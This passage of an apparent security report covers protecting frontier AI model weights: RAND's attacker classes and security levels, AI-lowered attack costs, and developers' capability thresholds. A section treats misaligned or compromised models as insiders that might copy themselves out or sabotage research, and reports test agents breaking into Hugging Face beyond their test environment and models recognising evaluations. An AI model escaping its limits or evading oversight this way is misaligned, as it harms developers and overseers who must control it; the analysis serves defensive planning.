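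The attack also counts as successful if it merely brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft may take several steps. If it takes three, each with a 70% chance of success given that the earlier ones worked, the chance of completing them all is about 34%. For both reasons, a defender can't simply use a score as the chance of theft when calculating expected harm.

Repeated attempts push the probability the other way. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

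1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. RAND's rule would treat this attack as infeasible, because a 5% chance falls within a score of 1.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. Ten groups that rely on the same software flaw will all fail once the developer fixes it, and a clumsy attempt may alert the defender to the rest. The table therefore overstates the danger from copies of one attack and is a better guide to attempts that use different routes.

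Even a developer that has reached the right security level is more likely to be breached as the number of attempts grows. Suppose its defences stop four out of five OC4 operations, which would satisfy RAND's goal of stopping "most" of them. If states mount five independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A threat model that records only the attackers' class leaves out this difference between one determined state and several.

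### From guidelines to control sets

RAND originally described the levels as guidelines rather than requirements. More formal versions followed in 2026. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, breaks that level down into 262 controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They cover 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders, and RAND designed them to be introduced in stages over six to 12 months.

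The number 31 does not follow directly from the 2024 scores, in which 29 vectors score above 1 for OC3, so RAND must have changed the list, the scores or the cut-off. The greater detail is still useful because an auditor can check whether a company has introduced a specific control, whereas "an insider-threat programme" can mean almost anything.

Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

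At the other end of the scale, Thiergart and colleagues base their draft SL5 standard on the same attacker as RAND's OC5, the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating AI research, and they suggest a state might spend that much either to obtain the company's models or to prevent a rival from having them. A state with the second aim could sabotage the company instead of stealing from it, so the draft covers integrity and availability, which RAND left out of its 2024 study.

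Technology alone can't protect a company from an attacker this strong, so the company also has to vet its staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can do this well enough, or whether it would need help from a government, which has access to information and legal powers that companies lack.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could now build SL5 facilities with proven technology, but only for running trained models. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These limits might suit a government service that runs one model, but researchers who change their models and code every day would find them hard to accept.

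### Where the experts disagreed

The scale is least certain for the strongest attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, and about the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed over details of SL3, and fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

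The experts also disagreed about specific measures. Some insisted, for example, that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave the system extremely useful and compatible with ordinary work. Others thought these limits would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

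State capabilities are hard to estimate partly because the best evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. A count of publicly known attacks would therefore underestimate what states can do, and readers outside government cannot check the experts' higher estimates. The OC5 scores are reasonable inputs for planning, but a one-point difference between two of them should carry little weight.

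RAND's analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government used intelligence services or police powers against domestic firms.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used a somewhat more systematic method for algorithmic insights. Their experts judged whether an attack was feasible and whether the proposed measures would counter it, and the researchers compared the two judgements to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. This tests the defences more directly than scoring attacks against a poorly defended company, although it still relies on opinion.

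### An employee and a criminal gang in one class

OC3 covers both a criminal syndicate, which has money, skills and tools but starts outside the company, and a disgruntled researcher, who may have none of these but can already log in. RAND groups them because defending against either requires a similar level of investment, but it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. Its SL3 therefore includes the measures against both.

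This approach is cautious for a company that fully reaches SL3. It causes more trouble for a company that stops at SL2, which does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A manager who reads the scale as a ranking of attackers' budgets might conclude that SL2 protects against everyone with less than $10,000, but an employee with access to the weights may need to spend nothing.

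Grouping outside criminals and insiders together in OC3 also makes priorities harder to set. A company with a small, carefully vetted staff and a widely used online service may have more to fear from outside criminals. Another company, with few connections to the internet but hundreds of employees who can access its weights, may have more to fear from insiders. Both could describe their problem as OC3. A threat model should list insiders separately, with the access each group of employees has, even if the company uses SL3 as its overall target.

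### What AI does to the price of an attack

RAND sorts attackers into classes on the assumption that a more capable attack needs more people or more money. AI systems weaken that assumption, because an attacker may be able to replace skilled labour with a model.

An earlier RAND study tested whether AI chatbots helped people with capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which participants break into a prepared system to find hidden text. The participants, who included novices and technically skilled users, had eight hours and access to the leading models of August 2025. Most struggled, almost nobody solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots produced no statistically significant improvement.

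In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself. Using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour. The total cost was under $20, less than one-fiftieth of an OC1 attacker's maximum budget. The people running it gave simple instructions with no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

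The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from letting a model act on its own instead of advising a person. This matters little to a defender, because an attacker can use both. A more serious limitation is that nobody was defending the target systems. Real defenders can notice an intruder and respond, and they can use AI too. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon, but they do not claim that a novice could break into a well-defended AI company.

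Anthropic rated the risk posed by people who used AI for cyber operations. The share it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Anthropic also found that attackers no longer need the most advanced technical skills to work through every stage of an attack. The ratings are the company's own and cover only activity it detected, so the rise may partly reflect better detection.

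In a separate case described in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Google found criminals preparing to attack many targets through a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker has not yet identified or fixed. Google judged with high confidence that the criminals had used AI to develop a way to exploit it. In 2024, RAND marked seven attack vectors as likely to change quickly. These included tricking staff and guessing passwords, but not finding and exploiting zero-days.

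The scale can accommodate some of these changes because RAND defines each class by comparison. OC3, for example, covers operations roughly as capable as ten professionals working for several months. If one person with AI agents can do the same work, that person belongs in OC3 regardless of what the operation costs. The measures in SL3 may still be appropriate, but more people will be able to mount the attacks it is supposed to stop. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an increase from five attempts to 20 would raise the chance of at least one success from 23% to 64%.

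Some scores will also need revision. Finding and exploiting a zero-day scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so measures against it begin at SL2. If AI tools raise the OC1 score to 2, those measures would begin at SL1 under RAND's rule. RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for software supply-chain attacks. A year later, experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at a workshop considered these attacks highly feasible for every class of attacker. The studies covered different assets and used different rating methods, so this difference is only weak evidence that the attacks have become easier.

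AI tools probably narrow the gap between OC1 and OC3 more than the gap between OC3 and OC5. Twelve of the 38 vectors involve physical access or human intelligence, such as planting a device or getting an agent hired. Software can help plan these operations, but people still have to carry them out. Software also can't provide the legal cover or access to communications networks that a state has. States can use AI too, so their advantage may remain large even as ordinary criminals improve.

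### The model as an insider

AI companies increasingly give their own models the kind of access they give employees, letting them write code, run experiments and use internal tools. A model with this access could be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend, or compromised, meaning it acts for an outside attacker who has, for example, tampered with its training data. Either kind might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, and Thiergart and colleagues treat such models as a distinct type of insider threat.

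A model can also leak information without any hostile aim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a coding assistant with access to most of a company's code. An employee who is not allowed to see a confidential project could ask an ordinary question and receive an answer based on that project. Restricting the employee's access to the project's files would not help if the assistant can read them on the employee's behalf.

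RAND's scale has no suitable place for an AI model as an attacker. It assumes that insiders have much less expertise than a professional criminal group, but a model could combine an employee's access with such a group's hacking skills. SL3 includes separate defences against insiders and criminal groups, and these may not be enough against an attacker with both advantages.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that the risk is more than hypothetical. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without an outside hacker taking control of them. A threat model would have missed the attack if it assumed that agents would stay inside their test environment or if it covered only OpenAI's own assets.

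The incident is weaker evidence about a model stealing its own weights. An agent could break into another company without being able to find and copy terabytes of its own weights, or wanting to. But the incident does show that a developer cannot rely on its agents to respect the limits of a test, and that they can do real damage when they don't.

Many defences against spies, such as the limit on outgoing data and the two-person rule for critical operations, would also work against a misaligned model. Thiergart and colleagues expect a substantial overlap, and their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models. However, a background check reveals nothing about a model, and the threat of prosecution may not deter one.

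A developer also has powers over a model that it does not have over its staff. It can record every command the model issues, test it repeatedly in invented situations and withdraw its access immediately. These powers are useful only if someone reviews the records and the model can't alter them. Tests may also miss behaviour that appears only in real work.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements to AI security with help from more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness, but it was not among the ten improvements rated most important. The ranking suggests that the participants saw this work as a relatively cheap precaution, but it does not measure how likely such an attack is. The paper discloses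 that several contributors work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring of AI agents.

A company can begin this precaution by recording what it would record about an employee: which systems the model can reach, which credentials it holds, what it can do without approval and who can stop it. The company then has to add the model's hacking ability, as measured in tests, and update the record whenever it installs a stronger model with the same permissions.

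## How developers define a dangerous capability

A security team deciding which models need the strongest protection can start from its own company's definitions. Many leading developers publish a frontier safety policy, which ties a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards and security measures. The level of capability at which a policy calls for stronger measures is a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

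Most thresholds combine five variables: the domain, the person or group helped, the amount of help, the baseline for comparison and the scale of the resulting harm. The amount of help is the uplift:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with the baseline tools

The uplift a model provides depends partly on who is using it. A model that explains laboratory technique well might help a chemistry graduate a great deal and an experienced weapons scientist hardly at all, so it could cross a threshold written for the graduate but not one written for the scientist. Some thresholds instead describe what the model can do on its own.

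### Chemical and biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

| Variable | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
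|---|---|---|
| Domain | Making or obtaining chemical or biological weapons, and deploying them | Designing a new agent and taking it all the way to deployment |
| Who is helped | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much | The model can "significantly help" | The model can "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |
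| Baseline | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is based on what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck in misuse threat models. Anthropic assumes that the scarcity of top specialists is the main obstacle to a capable, well-funded team developing a new weapon. A model that saves the team months of routine work doesn't cross the threshold if the team still has to recruit the specialist.

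The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2023, and three successive models raise the chance to 3%, 6% and 10%. The third model makes success ten times as likely as it was with the 2023 tools, but less than twice as likely as it was with the second model. A developer that always compared a new model with the last one could find only modest uplift each time while the total kept growing. CB-2's fixed date prevents this. A moving baseline is suited to measuring how much a thief would gain, because the thief can already use other available models.

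Anthropic has revised its definition of novel-weapons capability more than once. Version 2.2 of its policy, which METR quotes, had a threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A later version referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3, in May 2026, introduced the present test of whether a model can replace a specialist, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The change looks substantive, though, because a model could give an expert team substantial help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. A model that doesn't cross the new threshold might therefore still have crossed the old one.

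OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical threats is close to CB-1. A model reaches High if it gives "novices" meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is roughly the person Anthropic has in mind. Microsoft calls someone with a science education "medium-skilled", and also rates a model High if it helps that person with a known weapon. Microsoft reserves Critical for a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person seeking a known weapon. A defender comparing these policies therefore has to check whom each level describes as well as what the level is called.

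### Hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each capability the company tracks. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

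Version 2 of the framework rates a model's hacking capability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to running cyber operations at scale. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

There are also two ways to reach Critical. A model with suitable tools could, without human intervention, find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. Or a model could devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

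Neither level specifies whom the model would help. High concerns the labour that an attacker no longer needs, so a model could reach it using only techniques that good human hackers already know, if it could do the same work thousands of times over. Critical requires success against stronger defences with less human direction. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Model Forum's example of economic damage is lower, at tens of billions.

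This wording may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI still applied the Critical threshold to its Astra model in September.

### Automating AI research

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum capabilities the model would need. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, has two levels for AI research:

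- **Acceleration.** People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
- **Automation.** The model can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

The acceleration level depends on what has already happened, so a company could reach it before noticing, while the automation level depends on what the model can do, even if nobody has yet used it that way.

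Anthropic combines similar ideas in a single threshold with two alternative conditions. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines in more detail than DeepMind does. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without them. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

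Doubling the rate of progress is a stiffer requirement than it sounds, because AI developers measure progress in multiples. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together make a ninefold gain:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in one would bring

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest, equal to three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would give a combined growth of 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the normal overall rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

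In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress shrank enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. It reasoned that the trend might just continue, and that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. This reading is sensible for forecasting Anthropic's own progress but less useful to a defender, because the tools would speed up research just as much for whoever stole them.

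OpenAI also has thresholds for AI research. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

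### The policies compared

| Domain | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | High: meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | A single level: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
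| Novel chemical and biological weapons | CB-2: replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a regulated or novel biological threat unaided | No separate level |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | No High or Critical threshold; listed only as a research category | Covered by the level for chemical and biological weapons |
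| Hacking | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to operations at scale. Critical: defeats well-defended systems without human guidance | A single level: help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the rate of progress | High: a capable assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or a fivefold speed-up | Acceleration: progress substantially above historical rates. Automation: does the work of any AI research team |

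OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. A security team at OpenAI would have to check both documents.

Anthropic and DeepMind also have thresholds for misaligned systems. Anthropic's applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. Because this threshold depends partly on how people use a model, the same model could meet it as an agent that helps train its successor but not as a customer's chatbot.

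Other developers differ in what they count as crossing a threshold. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and considers how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" the scenarios that lead to them. Under that wording, a model that helps an attacker might stay below the top level if the attacker could do the same thing without it. Meta's policy covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons but not AI research, according to METR's December 2025 comparison. xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so its decisions are easier to check but depend on how well the benchmarks represent the danger. Microsoft grades capabilities from low to critical, while Amazon sets critical thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research.

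### What a security team can learn from a definition

| Definition | Harm | Implied attacker | Models in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | A catastrophe caused with a known type of weapon | Individuals and groups with some scientific training | Any model that gives this help once its safeguards are gone |
| CB-2 | A new weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19 | A well-funded team that lacks a top specialist | Any model that could fill the specialist's place |
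| OpenAI's High for hacking | Many more attacks, with less labour | Not specified; anyone held back by a lack of skilled people | Models that automate operations or the discovery of vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI's Critical for hacking | Break-ins at many well-defended systems | Anyone with the model and suitable tools | Models still in development, as well as released ones |
| DeepMind's acceleration level | Other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner | A rival company or state with researchers and computing power | The models that a company's researchers use |
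| DeepMind's automation level | The same, with little need for researchers | A company or state with computing power | Any model that could run the research, even if nobody uses it that way |

The attacker column is an inference, because a threshold usually describes the person who would use the capability, and someone else may have to steal the model first. A science graduate is unlikely to break into a frontier developer, but could download weights that a more capable group had stolen and published. In 2025 Anthropic reasoned that the danger behind its earlier version of CB-1 came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give them that access.

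CB-2 describes a team with millions of dollars, which would put it between RAND's OC3 and OC4 if it spent all its money on hacking. But a weapons programme needs most of its money for other things, and its chemists and biologists may know nothing about computer networks. A defender can learn from the definition who would want the model, but much less about how good they would be at stealing it.

Product names can also mislead, because two products may share one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Someone who stole the weights would have the capabilities of both, so the security team has one asset to protect.

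Unreleased models are harder to keep track of. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and the measures against them. The reports cover all its publicly deployed models and any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. At a minimum, they must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A security team that worked only from the list of released products would miss these internal models.

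### How a developer decides that a model has crossed

Developers cannot test directly whether their models would help somebody cause a catastrophe, so they have to gather evidence from safer substitutes and make a judgement.

*Proxy tests* are tasks that resemble part of the dangerous activity. In OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In an Anthropic test, models try to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended system may be harder than rediscovering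 published ones, some of which a model might have read about in training.

Proxy tests work best for ruling a capability out. If a model fails at a simple step that the dangerous task requires, it probably can't complete the whole task. Passing that step is much weaker evidence that it can, and once models pass every easy test, the developer has no quick way to rule the capability out. Anthropic had this problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones, and its targets were simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

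A low score can also mislead if the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Its first policy also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in effective computing power could take a model to a threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because the science of testing was not mature enough to support one. Results are also harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes it harder to predict their behaviour in real use.

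In *expert red-teaming*, specialists try to obtain harmful help from a model and judge how useful it is. They can assess open-ended work that no automatic marking scheme covers, but the process is slow and outsiders cannot easily repeat it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 finding, notes that Anthropic depends on such labour-intensive evaluations for CB-2. The reviewers knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than an RNA design task that Anthropic had introduced in May 2026, more than three months before it released the model.

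*Uplift trials* measure the quantity in the definition most directly. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only the baseline tools, then compare the results. Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small trials can miss large effects. If one person in 20 succeeds without the model and four in 20 succeed with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Trials in which people consult a chatbot can also underestimate a model that acts on its own, as a comparison of RAND's earlier hacking study with its later one using Claude Code suggests. Nobody could recruit enough world-leading specialists for a conventional trial of CB-2.

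A developer makes a *precautionary finding* when the evidence is incomplete. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for hacking. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Such a finding starts the stronger precautions before anyone has proved that the model needs them. A mistaken finding causes some delay, whereas waiting for proof could let someone steal a Critical model from systems built to protect a weaker one.

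In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI research threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it still did much of the analysis that a crossing would have required.

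The developer normally makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that may oversee the decisions. Outsiders also contribute evidence. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

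### The findings of 2026

| Date | Subject | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Below Anthropic's AI research threshold |
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 reached; CB-2 not reached, with some uncertainty |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical for hacking |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not reached; below the AI research threshold, with uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's research as a whole | AI research threshold met, on the basis of expected future models |

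Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made the classification 25 days after announcing that it could not rule the capability out. Between those dates, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary.

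Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so if a model is rated Critical, a successor twice as good at hacking would get the same label. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this by asking signatories to define at least one risk tier that their model has not reached.

Anthropic's findings on AI research are harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and not close to replacing the company's scientists and engineers. The doubt was about the other condition, the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in an unredacted version of the report.

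The estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold of 2 that a small change in method could push it over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

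Anthropic then changed its position within days, in the documents it filed for its stock market listing. On 2 November it told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 9 November it published its finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. These statements can all be true because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, nevertheless disputes the finding that Mythos 5.2 itself had not met the threshold in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

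Expected progress is worth counting because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time benchmark results reveal it. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind or when it expected them.

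The November finding, unlike the one about Astra, doesn't identify a model for a security team to protect. Whatever is producing the acceleration is spread across the models Anthropic's researchers use, the models still in training, and the code and insights behind these models.

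## How capability thresholds set security requirements

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but a security team also has to know whom to keep out. Deriving security requirements from a threshold therefore means judging who would want the capability, which of those people could steal it, and how much it is worth spending to stop them. Google DeepMind explains this reasoning for each of its thresholds. Other developers leave more of it implicit, and lawmakers mostly base their requirements on something other than a capability.

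### Google DeepMind: a level for each threshold

In February 2025, Google DeepMind began recommending a security level for each of its critical capability levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its 2025 recommendations were SL2 for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, SL3 for accelerating AI research and SL4 for automating it. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which came out in April and which Google DeepMind still listed as the newest version in late July, keeps the levels for AI research and raises the level for weapons to a new grade, 2+.

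| Threshold | Level | Why protect the weights | Why go no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The groups that would gain most are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3 theft |
| Hacking | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm, so the cost to innovation is probably not justified |
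| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Large-scale changes in beliefs and behaviour could cause severe harm | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could reach stronger models and other dangerous capabilities sooner | The speed-up comes from models combined with workflows, so the weights alone are worth less |
| Automation of AI research | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon go far beyond the other thresholds | No reason given; Google DeepMind accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial |

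Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, a review of training data for tampering, and staff who can respond to incidents at any hour. RAND puts the same attackers in OC3 and sets SL3 as the defence against them, so a model at 2+ has fewer defences against them than one at SL3. Google DeepMind reserves some measures for level 3, including the two most likely to stop an employee who has passed the background check and has a login: preventing any one person from getting access alone and preventing data from leaving.

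Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for weapons and hacking capabilities, but for different reasons. Harm from weapons would be hard to defend against, but the people who would gain most from stealing the model are not skilled at theft. For hacking, Google DeepMind accepts that capable thieves might want the model, but expects defenders to cope with the results. Its recommendation for hacking therefore leaves some risk of theft by states, because it judges that the burden of preventing it would outweigh the benefit.

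If the speed-up in AI research comes from combining models with workflows, a thief will want the code and methods that connect them as well as the weights. That is a fair reason to value the weights a little less and to protect the code and methods more.

Google DeepMind adopts the goals and principles of RAND's security levels, but not the specific measures RAND lists. An outsider who knows that a model has level 3 protection therefore knows roughly whom Google DeepMind wants to stop, but not which controls it uses. The levels are also recommendations to the whole field, and Google DeepMind can accept a lower level for its own model if it judges that level adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models to the same degree.

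Version 3.1 also introduces lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and another models that might evade oversight and undermine human control. Neither has a numbered security level, so the company decides case by case what security is adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes the tracked levels and 2+ as improvements but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

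### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic used to group its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. Anthropic defined ASL-3 itself, with one standard for deployment and another for security. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, required the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model that reached the predecessor of the CB-1 threshold, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy also required that standard for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

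The standard was unusually specific about attackers.

| ASL-3 covered | ASL-3 did not cover |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with a novel attack or a recruited insider |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks using zero-day flaws |
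| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees who have access to systems that process weights, or who can request it |
| Employees without that access | Insiders working for a state |

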